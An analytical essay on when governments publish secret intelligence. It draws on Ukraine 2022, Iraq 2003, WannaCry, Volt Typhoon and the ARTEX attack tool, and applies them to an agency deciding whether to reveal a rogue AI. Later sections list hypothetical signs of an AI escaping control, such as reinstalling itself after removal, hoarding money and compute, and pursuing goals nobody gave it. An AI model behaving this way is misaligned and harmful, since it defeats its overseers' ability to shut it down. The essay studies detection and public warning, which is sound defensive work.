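Governments sometimes publish valuable secrets because they expect to benefit. When President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, on 23 September 1949, he said only that the United States had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. He didn't give the date or site of the test, or say how the United States had detected it. Soviet officials could probably guess that American aircraft had collected the fallout, but this would have done little to help them hide later open-air tests, because fallout drifts across borders. The announcement therefore risked little, and it let Truman tell Americans about the test before Stalin could.

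In October 1962 the Kennedy administration published its finding that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, along with the evidence for it. The Soviet government denied the claim and accused the Americans of making it up. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, responded by showing photographs there of the missile sites. According to *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022), the aim was to embarrass the Soviet government and win support for a naval blockade of Cuba. The photographs came from U-2 spy planes, which had been public knowledge since the Soviets shot one down in 1960, but publishing such pictures can still teach other countries to hide their sites better.

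### The case for publishing

Strategic disclosure means releasing intelligence to change what an adversary, an ally or the public does. Its best-known advocates practised it under President Biden: William Burns as director of the CIA, Avril Haines as Director of National Intelligence, and Jake Sullivan as national security adviser.

They argue that a government planning an attack in secret needs surprise, and often an excuse, and that publishing the plan can spoil both. Burns said that American disclosures had denied President Putin his "false narratives" and put him "on his back foot". Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford University, made a similar case in The Atlantic in March 2022. She stressed timing, because people who have already accepted a false story are hard to talk out of it. She also thought that exposure would unsettle Putin and make it harder for other governments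 to stay uninvolved.

Sullivan adds that disclosure builds trust, because the public can see that the government is tracking a threat and responding to it. Eric Green, who handled Russia at the National Security Council, told Calabresi that officials felt a "duty to inform the public" about a possible war. He also said they would have been in "an untenable situation" if they had kept quiet and the public had later found out that they knew. Officials who knew about a rogue AI would have the same worry, especially if its victims held their own evidence.

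Dylan and Maguire think this kind of pressure is growing. Journalists, security companies and amateur investigators can now buy satellite pictures and search social media for evidence that only governments used to have. An agency gains less from keeping a secret that someone else may soon publish, and it may prefer to publish its own version first.

None of these officials denies the danger to sources. Haines said that agencies had put "blood and sweat and tears" into obtaining sources, and that losing them could lead to deaths. Advocates of disclosure think that careful editing can make the risk acceptable and that agencies waste intelligence if nobody acts on it. Jeremy Fleming, then the director of GCHQ, said that "intelligence is only worth collecting if we use it".

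### The private warnings, October and November 2021

In mid-October 2021, Biden's advisers told him that Russia was preparing to attack Ukraine from several directions. Their evidence came from intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images. They expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within days and install a friendly government. Biden first shared the warning privately, giving the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy some of the details at a summit in Rome at the end of the month. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible, according to *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study (Jones, 2026).

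Burns flew to Moscow in early November to warn Putin, who was at his Black Sea residence and would speak only by phone. Burns used a partly declassified version of the briefing to show that the Americans knew about the plan without revealing how they knew. Putin ignored the warning and talked about an American warship. When Burns got home, Biden asked him whether Putin was going to invade, and Burns said yes. This account comes from a Taipei Times article based on more than 100 interviews.

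The CIA and MI6 had already sent memos to Kyiv. On 2 November the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, briefed President Zelensky, and in mid-November the British defence secretary told him that Russia would invade and only the timing was uncertain. Zelensky feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy before Russia attacked. That month he sent a senior security official to a European capital with a secret message that the war scare was fake.

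Haines presented the intelligence to NATO in Brussels in mid-November, and the head of MI6 supported her. Some allied officials dismissed the idea of an invasion outright, while others worried that a strong NATO response would provoke one. Biden ordered his staff to share more with allies and suggested making some of the intelligence public. He turned to publication only after private warnings had failed to move Putin or convince most of the allies.

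### The public campaign, December 2021 to February 2022

The first release was an authorised leak. On 3 December The Washington Post reported that Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts in early 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. The White House had given the newspaper a declassified document with satellite photographs. According to the document, Russia might use 100 battalion tactical groups (units with their own tanks and artillery), 50 of which were already in place. Russia denied it was preparing for war.

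In January officials began to expose the excuses Russia might use. On 14 January the Pentagon's spokesman said that Russia had positioned operatives for a false-flag operation in eastern Ukraine, an attack staged so that Ukraine would get the blame. On 20 January the United States accused Russian intelligence of recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government. It named four people, including two sitting members of parliament.

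On 22 January, Britain's Foreign Office said that Moscow was looking to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv and was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former member of Ukraine's parliament. The statement gave no evidence. Murayev ridiculed it, pointing out that Russia had banned him from entering the country. Three days later the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament that declassifying "compelling intelligence" of this kind was meant to help achieve "credible deterrence". The claim about Murayev was never tested, because Russia failed to take Kyiv.

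The most detailed accusation came on 3 February, when American officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity, with corpses, actors playing mourners and Turkish-made drones as props. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked the State Department spokesman, Ned Price, for the evidence. Price answered that he had just delivered it, and Lee replied that Price had only made "a series of allegations". The exchange spread widely, and White House staff concluded that releases would work only if people found them credible. The British government said its own analysis agreed with the American claim, but the public still had to rely on the word of governments.

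On 10 February the intelligence agencies told the White House to expect an attack around 16 or 17 February. The next day, Sullivan told Americans to leave Ukraine because the invasion could begin "any day now". When Russia said it was pulling troops back, American officials replied that it had just added about 7,000. On 17 February Blinken told the UN Security Council that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one". An explosion shook Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine, the following day, and separatist leaders there asked Moscow to intervene. The invasion began on 24 February.

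### How officials cleared a release

The first requests were simply emails on the government's classified network. By early 2024 the White House had a regular procedure, which Calabresi describes:

1. White House officials see a secret they would like to publish and ask Sullivan for permission to try. He agreed about two-thirds of the time.
2. Intelligence staff at the National Security Council rewrite the finding to hide its source and send it to ODNI.
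3. An ODNI office of fewer than ten people handles the request. A standard form records who wants the release, who will use it, the deadline, the proposed wording, the origin of the intelligence and the reason for declassifying it.
4. ODNI agrees the wording with the agency that produced the secret. Some cases go up to the head of that agency.
5. A spokesman briefs reporters, or officials give the material to a newspaper.

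Sullivan said that the intelligence agencies made the final decision on each release. The president could legally have overruled them.

Requests usually took weeks, but they could be cleared much faster. On the evening of 22 February 2022, cabinet-level officials learned at a meeting that the invasion was about to start. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, was still in the State Department building after seeing Blinken. Two officials left the meeting to write a version he was allowed to hear, and one of them got it cleared within 15 minutes. Kuleba later said it named the Russian units, their targets and the order of events. A private warning to one trusted person is easier to clear than a public one, but this case shows that a government can issue a usable tearline very quickly when senior officials want it.

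Before the Ukraine crisis, ODNI received one or two requests a month. It later received many more than that on some days, but it wouldn't say how many were for publication and how many were for private use.

Officials also withheld a lot. They rarely shared raw intelligence, such as the text of an intercept, even with most allies. For publication, White House staff considered only assessments in which the agencies had high confidence, because weaker ones about Iraq had proved false. That standard would exclude many early sightings of a rogue AI, since an agency might take months to become confident that nobody was directing it.

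The British system worked similarly. In late 2021 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's agreed assessments, judged an invasion "highly likely". Officials then began vetting material from GCHQ, MI6 and their American partners for publication. One insider said a highly classified report could be on his desk one day and in public the next. In February 2022 the government set up a Government Information Cell, which drew staff from several departments to expose Russian propaganda.

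### What the campaign achieved

The campaign didn't stop the invasion. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, thinks it would have been naive to expect that. Biden had ruled out sending American troops, and Putin expected to win quickly and to survive sanctions. But British and American officials had said publicly that they hoped to deter or dissuade him, so they failed at one of their own aims. Dylan and Maguire ask whether Putin could have backed down without losing face once his plans were public. He probably could have. He had always denied having such plans, so he could have sent his troops home and mocked the Americans for panicking.

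Exposing the pretexts worked better. Russia and the separatists blamed Ukraine for the explosion in Donetsk and other incidents, but Western governments had expected such accusations and didn't accept them. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called Russia's talk of genocide in eastern Ukraine "ridiculous". Huminski found that the releases did much less to shape opinion outside the West, and he noted that Russia may not have needed a pretext that convinced Western audiences.

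Some officials also say that the disclosures delayed the war. John Kirby, then the Pentagon's spokesman, said "we know it bought at least a week". Jones also concludes that the disclosures caused a delay, by spreading distrust among Russian officials and forcing them to change their plans. American intercepts reportedly showed Russian officers upset that their plans had become public, which is some evidence of distrust. The evidence of delay is weaker. According to a Western intelligence report that officials described to journalists, China had asked Russia not to invade before the end of the Beijing Winter Olympics, which closed on 20 February. That request could explain a delay from 16 to 24 February even if the disclosures had no effect. Dylan and Maguire leave the question to future historians with access to Russian records.

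The strongest evidence is that, after roughly a month of briefings, allied governments that still doubted the intelligence agreed to start planning in case it was right. This happened before the invasion, so the invasion can't have caused it. Several countries agreed on sanctions in the last days before the attack, and allies increased their military aid two days after it. Huminski concludes that the American effort at least laid the groundwork for a faster response than might otherwise have been possible.

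However, much of this persuasion happened in private, so it is hard to say how much publication added. Dylan and Maguire argue that the public releases made it harder for France and Germany to ignore the intelligence they received privately, because members of parliament and journalists could ask about it. Germany's position did harden as the releases became more frequent. In December Scholz's government seemed to want a new start with Moscow, but by mid-February he was threatening "serious consequences". Yet he wouldn't promise to cancel a new gas pipeline from Russia, or to send Ukraine lethal weapons, until Russia recognised the separatist regions and invaded. On those issues Russia's actions seem to have persuaded him more than American intelligence did.

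The advocates most like to compare 2022 with 2014, when Russia seized Crimea using soldiers in unmarked uniforms. In 2014, senior intelligence officials stopped the Obama White House from sharing their intelligence even with NATO, and the allies' response was confused and divided. In 2022 the allies knew more and responded faster. The comparison suggests that disclosure helped, but the 2022 invasion was also far larger and impossible to disguise, so it would probably have united most of the allies anyway.

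All three studies rely mainly on the order of events and on what Western officials have said. Many of those officials ran the campaign and would like people to think it worked.

### Why Kyiv and Paris weren't convinced

In mid-January Burns told Zelensky that Russian airborne troops planned to seize Hostomel airport outside Kyiv. A week later Zelensky released a video telling Ukrainians not to listen to predictions of war. Some of his military and intelligence officials made limited preparations without telling him. French officials also believed, almost until the invasion, that Putin was bluffing, and the head of French military intelligence later lost his job.

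Hiding the sources made the American warning less convincing. One European foreign minister recalled the message as "You have to take our word for it", and after Iraq some governments wouldn't. Sullivan disputes that more evidence would have helped. He thought the allies had seen overwhelming evidence but were convinced an invasion made no sense. The French ambassador to Ukraine at the time partly supports him, saying France had the same information about the troops at the border but judged Putin's thinking differently. More pictures of tanks wouldn't have settled that disagreement. An intercepted conversation about the plan might have, but that was the kind of material officials were least willing to share.

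The doubters were right that Russia's force was too small to occupy Ukraine, but they wrongly assumed that Putin knew this too. The CIA and MI6 correctly predicted the invasion but expected a quick Russian victory, and that error did some harm. In November 2021 Ukraine's new defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, visited the Pentagon and asked for more and better weapons. The Americans refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine. A government that warns of a disaster can discourage people from helping if it also convinces them that the victim is doomed.

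The Americans also named a likely day for the attack, and when nothing happened that day they became vaguer about the timing. People may stop listening after a few warnings like that. A warning that works can also look like a false alarm. In 1961 Britain sent troops to Kuwait because its intelligence agencies expected an Iraqi attack, which never came. The troops may have prevented it, or Iraq may never have meant to attack. If an agency publicised a rogue AI and got it shut down within hours, many people might think the agency had exaggerated.

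### Whether the releases cost any sources

No source is publicly known to have been lost because of the Ukraine disclosures. This is weak evidence that none was lost, because agencies seldom admit such losses and Russia would also have reason to hide what it discovered. Huminski thinks Moscow has certainly looked for the leaks or soon will. Jones warns that an adversary learns from every release which person or organisation the Americans are watching, however carefully they edit it.

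Indirect evidence suggests that the damage was limited. After the first release in December, American agencies learned more, including the plan for Hostomel in January. In October 2022, eight months into the war, the United States reportedly intercepted a message from Russia's top commander in Ukraine about possibly using a tactical nuclear weapon. The agencies could still have lost an individual informant or wiretap, but Russia doesn't seem to have cut off their access to intelligence entirely.

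Under the earlier inequality, p × H > q × V, the Ukraine case was unusually favourable to publishing. The harm at stake, H, was a major European war. The source's value, V, was limited because a source on the invasion plan would lose much of its value once the invasion began. Commercial satellite pictures kept q low, since anyone could have bought them. Publishing could easily have been the right choice even if a warning had only a small chance of working.

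Disclosure can damage an intelligence source, as it did in Britain in 1927. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin and his ministers quoted decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament, and later printed them, to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union. Moscow changed its codes, and for about two decades British codebreakers could read much less of its most secret diplomatic traffic. Officials in 2022 mostly published their conclusions instead of the underlying intelligence, which probably protected their sources but left Price with nothing to show a sceptical reporter.

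Some veterans still thought the Biden administration had gone too far. Burton Gerber, who once ran the CIA's operations against the Soviet Union, warned that Putin might plant false threats for the Americans to pick up, and that they could embarrass themselves by publishing one. Burns was less worried, but he said that disclosure should be "the exception, not the rule", because careless handling is the surest way to lose good intelligence.

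### Later uses

The White House soon used the method outside Ukraine. Before Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Kirby described how China might respond, including by firing missiles into the Taiwan Strait, in order to make any retaliation less shocking. The administration also released intelligence on Hamas's use of a hospital in Gaza and on Iranian weapons for the Houthis, a Yemeni group that was attacking ships.

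The 2023 release on Serbian forces near Kosovo looks like the clearest success, because the troops soon pulled back. Armed Serbs had killed a Kosovar police officer, and months of quiet diplomacy by Britain, Italy and others had failed to reduce tensions. Press coverage surged after Kirby's briefing, but Britain also announced that it was sending more troops to Kosovo. The release may have prompted some of the European pressure on Serbia, though nobody has shown that Serbia would have kept its troops there without it. It's also unclear whether Serbia ever intended to invade.

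Jon Finer, Sullivan's deputy, said in July 2023 that disclosures had helped deter Russian arms deals with China and Iran. Similar releases failed to stop North Korea from arming Russia or Iran from supporting the Houthis. Disclosure seems to work best on governments that care what the audience thinks and haven't yet committed to a course of action.

Frequent disclosure also causes problems. Britain's defence ministry had to hire more staff when its daily public intelligence updates on the war became unexpectedly popular. In the spring of 2022 unnamed American officials told reporters that US intelligence was helping Ukraine to kill Russian generals. Biden was reportedly furious and called the talk "reckless". Dylan and Maguire worry that officials who see approved releases every week may stop noticing the difference between a release and a leak. A former CIA official feared that a later White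 House would use the "declassification weapon" for its own ends.

### Who wanted to disclose

The Ukraine disclosures are better evidence of how presidents behave than of how agencies do. Biden and his staff pushed for the releases, and many of the officers who had collected the intelligence resisted. Some changed their minds once they saw how carefully the White House used their material. In 2014, the White House had been frustrated by secrecy but deferred to the agencies. If the NSA found a rogue AI, disclosure might similarly depend on whether the president cared enough to overrule the people who knew most about it.

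The 2022 campaign was also unusual in how much intelligence governments published. Western officials say that governments also held back intelligence when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and intervened in Syria in 2015. Counting Crimea, they withheld most of what they knew in three of these four Russian operations. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and officials may have learned from the first three. But a forecast based only on 2022 would probably overestimate how much governments will disclose next time.

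Jones doubts that disclosure on that scale will become normal, because the agencies still worry about their sources. He expects governments to keep disclosing intelligence, but more selectively, to rally support or to disrupt an adversary's plans without fighting. Burns, Haines and Sullivan left office in January 2025, and the Biden administration's principles for releases were policy, which a later president can ignore.

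## Whether the Ukraine precedent carries over to an AI

The officials who published intelligence about Ukraine hoped to change President Putin's mind. Nobody could influence a rogue AI this way, because it has no government to embarrass and no allies who might desert it. An agency that published evidence of one would instead be addressing those who could act on it, such as the owners of the computers the AI was using, cloud companies, the model's developer and other governments.

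This difference may not weaken the comparison much. The 2022 releases failed to deter Russia, and their best-supported success was getting doubtful allies to start planning. A warning about a rogue AI would only need to persuade doubtful recipients to prepare. Those recipients would also have more power over the outcome, since a cloud company that believed an NSA warning could switch off a server, while Germany could not have stopped the Russian invasion by believing the CIA.

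The agency could often get the same result privately, though. If the AI runs on four rented servers, only the company renting them out needs to know. The agency has to publish when too many people must act for it to contact each one, or when it doesn't know who they are. An AI that breaks in through a flaw in a popular email program could be inside any of 100,000 organisations, and only a public notice would reach them all. Publication might also help if a government were hiding that its laboratory had lost control of the model. That government could be shamed, so the methods used in 2022 would apply fairly directly.

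### What satellites could and couldn't show

In 2022 outsiders could check part of what the Americans told them. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes how commercial satellite pictures and social media posts let journalists and the public watch Russian troops gather. But the pictures couldn't show why the troops were there. Lomas's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, written for RUSI as the invasion began, notes that the build-up was undeniable but could have been either preparation for war or a bluff to win concessions.

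French military intelligence saw the build-up too but expected Russia not to invade because it would lose too much by doing so. According to Gustafson and his co-authors, the agency changed its mind only on the evening before the attack. The head of Germany's BND was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion started.

An AI's autonomy would be hard to observe directly, as Putin's intentions were. An agency could publish a rogue AI's internet addresses, and victims could find them in their own logs, but the addresses wouldn't show whether a person was directing the AI. In 2022, analysts looked for signs that made little sense if Russia was bluffing. Units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise didn't go home, and Russia moved blood supplies to the border. Evidence of autonomy would likewise have to be behaviour that is hard to explain if a person is in charge.

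### Evidence that nobody is in charge

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists signs of an AI-driven attack, including very fast decisions, rapid changes to requests that fail, and immediate use of newly found passwords. (The FBI writes "super intelligence" for ordinary artificial intelligence because of an executive order, as Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains.) These signs can distinguish an AI from a human hacker, but not a rogue AI from one that is doing what a criminal asked. With ARTEX, an AI hacking program that criminals and spies took up in 2026, a person types a goal in ordinary language and AI agents do most of the rest. Hours of attack traffic without a human instruction are therefore normal.

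An AI paying for itself doesn't prove much either. Amazon found groups with Chinese links using ARTEX to steal the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. The groups used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation", but people were still behind it. If they had abandoned it and left the agents running, the operation would have become a rogue AI, and the traffic might have looked exactly the same.

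Other evidence would be more useful, though people could fake or accidentally produce nearly all of it.

| Evidence | How an attack run by people could produce it | What publishing it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions reach the agent for weeks | The operator set a goal once, or uses a channel the agency can't see | Which connections the agency monitors |
| The agent sets itself up again after defenders remove it | The operator automated the repairs | Little, if the defenders have their own logs |
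| It collects money and computing power, but nobody spends the money or uses the stolen files | A patient criminal or spy is saving them | The agency's access to the agent's accounts |
| The agent's stored notes describe goals that no person gave it | The operator planted the notes | The agency's access to the agent's server |
| Its developers tell each other that they can't shut it down | They are mistaken, or want to avoid blame | A wiretap or an informant |

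The last two kinds of evidence are the most convincing, but disclosing them would do the most damage to sources. An agency would also have to consider deliberate deception, since a government that wanted to attack hospitals without retaliation could disguise its operation as a runaway AI.

Because attacks run by people are so much more common, even a good clue would usually be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency examines 1,000 AI-driven intrusions, and one of them is the work of a rogue AI. A clue appears in 95% of rogue cases and only 2% of the others. It would appear in about 20 intrusions run by people, so an intrusion with the clue has less than a 5% chance of being the rogue one. A second clue that is just as good and independent of the first would raise the chance to about 69%, and a third such clue would raise it to 99%. In practice the clues wouldn't be independent,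 because a careful operator who hides one sign of control will probably hide others.

### The cost of a false alarm

When Secretary of State Blinken warned the UN Security Council about the invasion, he said the United States would be relieved to be wrong and would "gladly accept any criticism", according to the Washington Examiner's *Antony Blinken*. He could say this because a false alarm would have meant peace. If an agency wrongly blames an attack on a rogue AI, the human attacker is still at large, and the police may have stopped looking for one. Cloud companies may have cut off innocent customers whose agents behaved similarly, and the model's developer may have lost its business over something a criminal did.

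A false alarm about a rogue AI would also make the agency's next warning less credible. Gustafson and his co-authors describe the usual dilemma, in which officials who warn too readily get ignored but those who wait for certainty may warn too late for anyone to act. American officials gave wrong dates for the attack on Ukraine, but the invasion soon restored their credibility. An agency that wrongly announced a rogue AI might never have its credibility restored by a later event.

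An ambiguous warning can cause alarm even when it is accurate. The FBI published a notice about ARTEX on 13 November 2026, a day after a run of technology outages began. Stanton (2026) had to explain in *What is ARTEX?* that nobody had found a link between the two.

### Iraq, 2003

The claims about Iraq's weapons, the worst false alarm in recent intelligence history, came with a great deal of published evidence. In September 2002 the British government released a dossier claiming that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the Security Council intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers. He also showed satellite photographs and drawings of lorries that he said were mobile factories for germ weapons. "These are not assertions," he told the council. Officials released much less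 raw intelligence about Ukraine in 2022.

American and British forces invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. The story of the lorries came mainly from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom the BND, but not the CIA, had questioned. He later admitted making it up. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

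Powell's recordings were genuine, however, and Iraqi officers had discussed clearing out sites before inspectors arrived. The Americans thought the officers were hiding weapons. A US military study of captured Iraqi records later concluded that the regime was trying to get rid of leftovers that could cause it trouble. An agency could make the same mistake with an intercepted message from a laboratory. Engineers complaining that they can't stop a model might be talking about a test, or about a different model from the one attacking hospitals.

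The public versions also dropped many of the doubts recorded in the secret ones. In the classified American estimate of October 2002, State Department analysts dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts thought some suspicious aluminium tubes were for rockets. An unclassified paper released the same month left out or blurred much of this. An agency that published its findings about a rogue AI would also be tempted to play down its doubts, because a warning full of qualifications is less likely to make anyone act.

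Outside checking caught one error before the Iraq war. The United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents about a supposed Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head told the Security Council that the documents weren't authentic. His staff could tell only because they had the documents.

Nineteen years later Blinken raised the subject without being asked. He said he knew that some people were recalling "previous instances where intelligence ultimately did not bear out" (Rev transcript, 2022), and he pointed to what everyone could see happening. Bayoumi, in *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren't believed about Ukraine*, blames Iraq for much of the disbelief in European capitals.

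Bayoumi's explanation is probably too simple. French analysts had their own reasons for doubt, about the cost of invading. Estonia's foreign intelligence service publicly forecast that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February. France and Germany had opposed the Iraq war and Estonia had supported it, which fits Bayoumi's explanation, but Estonia also borders Russia and has a long history of expecting the worst from it. Iraq seems to have made it easier for governments to dismiss a warning they already found implausible, and many people would find a warning about a rogue AI implausible too.

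### What an agency would have to publish

To be believed, an agency would first need to publish technical details that others could check in their own records, such as addresses, times and file names. Publishing these is usually easy, but they would prove only that an attack had happened.

The agency would then need to show why it thought nobody was directing the attack. It would have to release at least some of the evidence that most exposes its sources, and say how confident it was and which other explanations it had considered. Judging by Iraq, it should also publish any serious disagreement among its analysts.

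An agency could reduce the conflict by using the secret evidence as a tip and then finding fresh evidence from a less sensitive source. A cloud company that received a private warning could preserve the agent's disk, with its notes and instructions, before shutting the agent down. The developer could confirm that the model was its own and that the company had failed to stop it. The agency could then publish without mentioning its wiretap, unless the servers or the developer were in a hostile country.

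Another way is to show the secrets to a few trusted outsiders, who then vouch for the conclusion. Their endorsement can add less than it seems to. When the United States blamed North Korea for a cyberattack in December 2017, its spokesman said that five other governments had "seen our analysis" and agreed with it. If all five had read the same report, their agreement was weaker evidence than five separate investigations would have been. To vouch for a conclusion about a rogue AI, allied agencies would need to see the underlying evidence and preferably gather some of their own.

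### WannaCry, 2017

Official warnings about hostile code are a closer analogy than warnings about troops, because they go to people who run computers, as warnings about a rogue AI would. The WannaCry attack spread in May 2017 with the help of EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the NSA. The US government warned the public within hours but took seven months to blame North Korea.

Jeanette Manfra of the Department of Homeland Security described the first day, 12 May, at a White House press briefing that December. Her department heard first from partners in Asia and the Pacific, and then from Europe, that something unusual was happening. By mid-afternoon she was in touch with all the major internet providers, and by 9 p.m. more than 30 companies had joined her calls. That night the department published a technical alert to help defenders stop the program. The alert revealed no secret source,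 because the victims could see the ransom demand on their own screens.

By mid-June the NSA had linked the WannaCry attack to North Korea's spy agency with "moderate confidence". It circulated this finding only inside the government, but the press soon reported it (Concord Monitor, 2017). The NSA relied on the attackers' methods and targets, and on internet addresses in China that the spy agency had used before. Some security firms disputed North Korea's role (BBC, *NSA links Wannacry worm to North Korea*). Schneier (2017), in *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea*, was sceptical but open to persuasion, and wanted to see more of the evidence than the NSA would probably be comfortable releasing.

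In October the British security minister, Ben Wallace, said on the radio that Britain was "as sure as possible" that North Korea was behind WannaCry but that he couldn't go into the intelligence, according to Silicon UK's *Britain Blames North Korea For WannaCry Attack, Says Security Minister*. The formal accusations came in December. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017) called North Korean responsibility "highly likely" and gave no evidence.

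Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, denied at the White House briefing that the Americans had been slow. He thought the harm of a mistaken accusation would have outweighed the benefit of a quick one. He said the hard part was finding out "who is operating the keyboard and on whose behalf", and that his analysts had studied the attackers' habits as well as their code. He withheld some of the classified links. An agency investigating a rogue AI would have the harder job of showing that no person was directing it.

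Bossert said the United States had named North Korea to hold it accountable and to get companies and other countries to shut out its hackers. Microsoft and Facebook had disabled some of the hackers' accounts the week before. The accusation did the United States little harm, because relations with North Korea were already terrible. It also drew attention to the people who had used EternalBlue and away from the NSA, which had built it. When a reporter asked how far the NSA was to blame, Bossert said "not at all".

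Few of these motives would apply to an AI with no known owner. There would be nobody to punish, so officials would have less reason to finish the investigation and publish the findings. They would still have the same reason as in 2017 to issue a technical alert on the first night.

### Cyber Command's uploads

In November 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, began uploading malware samples to VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where security researchers can download and study them. The command said in *New CNMF initiative shares malware samples with cybersecurity industry* (2018) that it would share the unclassified samples it thought would do most for global cybersecurity.

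U.S. Cyber Command named no culprit for the first two malware samples it uploaded, though an outside researcher quoted by SC Media connected them to APT28, a Russian group. It attributed later samples to Lazarus, the North Korean group blamed for WannaCry. These included 11 samples in September 2019, six in February 2020 and five that May, according to Vumetric's *U.S. Cyber Command Shares More North Korean Malware Variants* (2020).

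*US Cyber Command starts uploading foreign APT malware to VirusTotal* (Cimpanu, 2018) reports that the samples came from the Defense Department's own networks. That helps explain why Cyber Command chose to disclose them. Publishing a program found on a Pentagon computer reveals no foreign wiretap, lets antivirus companies block the program, and forces the hackers to write something new. A Motherboard report, reposted by Net Services Group (2018), suggested that the uploads might also be a warning to the hackers. The announcement didn't mention when Cyber Command had found the first sample, so outsiders can't tell how long it had waited.

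The uploads are weak evidence about harder cases, because the command chose only from material that wasn't classified.

An agency could upload a rogue AI's hacking scripts in the same way. A working copy of the model would be the best possible evidence, since any laboratory could run it on an isolated machine and watch what it did. But uploading the model would be unsafe because criminals could download it too, so the agency would have to lend copies to a few laboratories and ask everyone else to trust those laboratories.

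### Volt Typhoon, 2023 and 2024

On 24 May 2023 American agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, published a joint advisory with their counterparts in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It concerned a Chinese state hacking group that Microsoft called Volt Typhoon. Microsoft published its own findings the same day, saying the group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted organisations in Guam, an American island with important military bases. The New York Times reported that intelligence agencies and Microsoft had spotted the intruders around February, about three months before they disclosed the hacking.

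In a second advisory on 7 February 2024, the agencies said that the group had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. This doesn't show that the agencies had known for that long. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications companies. The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt such services in a crisis, partly because its targets and behaviour didn't fit ordinary spying.

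The accusation against China is the closest recorded precedent for the argument an agency would have to make about an AI's autonomy. The accusers inferred a hidden purpose from behaviour that the obvious alternative did not explain well, and they published their conclusion without their most secret evidence. China rejected the accusation and said the hackers were ordinary criminals. Western companies largely accepted it, partly because Microsoft had its own evidence.

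The agencies withheld the victims' names but described the hackers' methods in detail, because they needed help finding the hackers. The group mostly used tools already built into Windows, which antivirus software doesn't block, so the owners of each network had to search their own logs. The United States has tens of thousands of water systems, too many for officials to visit. The FBI did telephone some victims, including the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which it called in November 2023. Investigators found that the hackers had been inside the utility's network for more than 300 days.

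Officials also acted before making an announcement. In December 2023 the FBI used a court order to delete the group's software from hundreds of American routers, and the Justice Department announced this on 31 January 2024. An agency worried about tipping off a rogue AI could likewise remove the copies it knew about before asking the public to look for the rest.

### ARTEX, 2026

ARTEX first appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) reported that attackers had been misusing it since at least August. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions had exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer took the program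 down on 8 October, but copies kept spreading, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

The FBI's notice therefore came about three months after the first known misuse. Secrecy probably explains little of that delay. Private researchers had exposed the misuse before the developer withdrew the program, and the FBI cited outside research throughout its notice. By November, the FBI had very little to lose by publishing and many possible victims to reach. Amazon released its own study on the same day as the notice.

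The FBI marked the notice for unlimited distribution and described the attackers' techniques at length, but blamed only "a variety of malicious cyber actors". Microsoft had already linked one of the attacks to hackers backed by the Chinese state, according to Greig. In its follow-up of 5 December, the FBI published about 100 internet addresses and reported attacks on government and law enforcement. Skinner noted that it didn't identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible. Four days earlier, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) had said that CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, had responded to "numerous" incidents involving ARTEX and similar programs. Greig reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) that CISA's spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected.

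### Which sightings would come out

The agencies that published these warnings have also kept quiet about intruders. Around 2010, American and Canadian eavesdroppers read the emails that unknown hackers were stealing from foreigners whose messages the agencies wanted. But Volt Typhoon's victims included American utilities, and the NSA gained nothing from leaving the hackers inside them.

Disclosure therefore seems most likely when the victims are in the agency's own country or an allied one and can protect themselves, especially if there are too many of them to warn one by one. It is also more likely when the evidence comes from the victims' own machines or when a private company has the same evidence. Disclosure is politically easier when the culprit is already an enemy, though ARTEX shows that the FBI will publish without naming a culprit. This pattern is based on only a handful of cases,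 and most of the cases that agencies kept secret are unknown, so it could be weaker than it looks.

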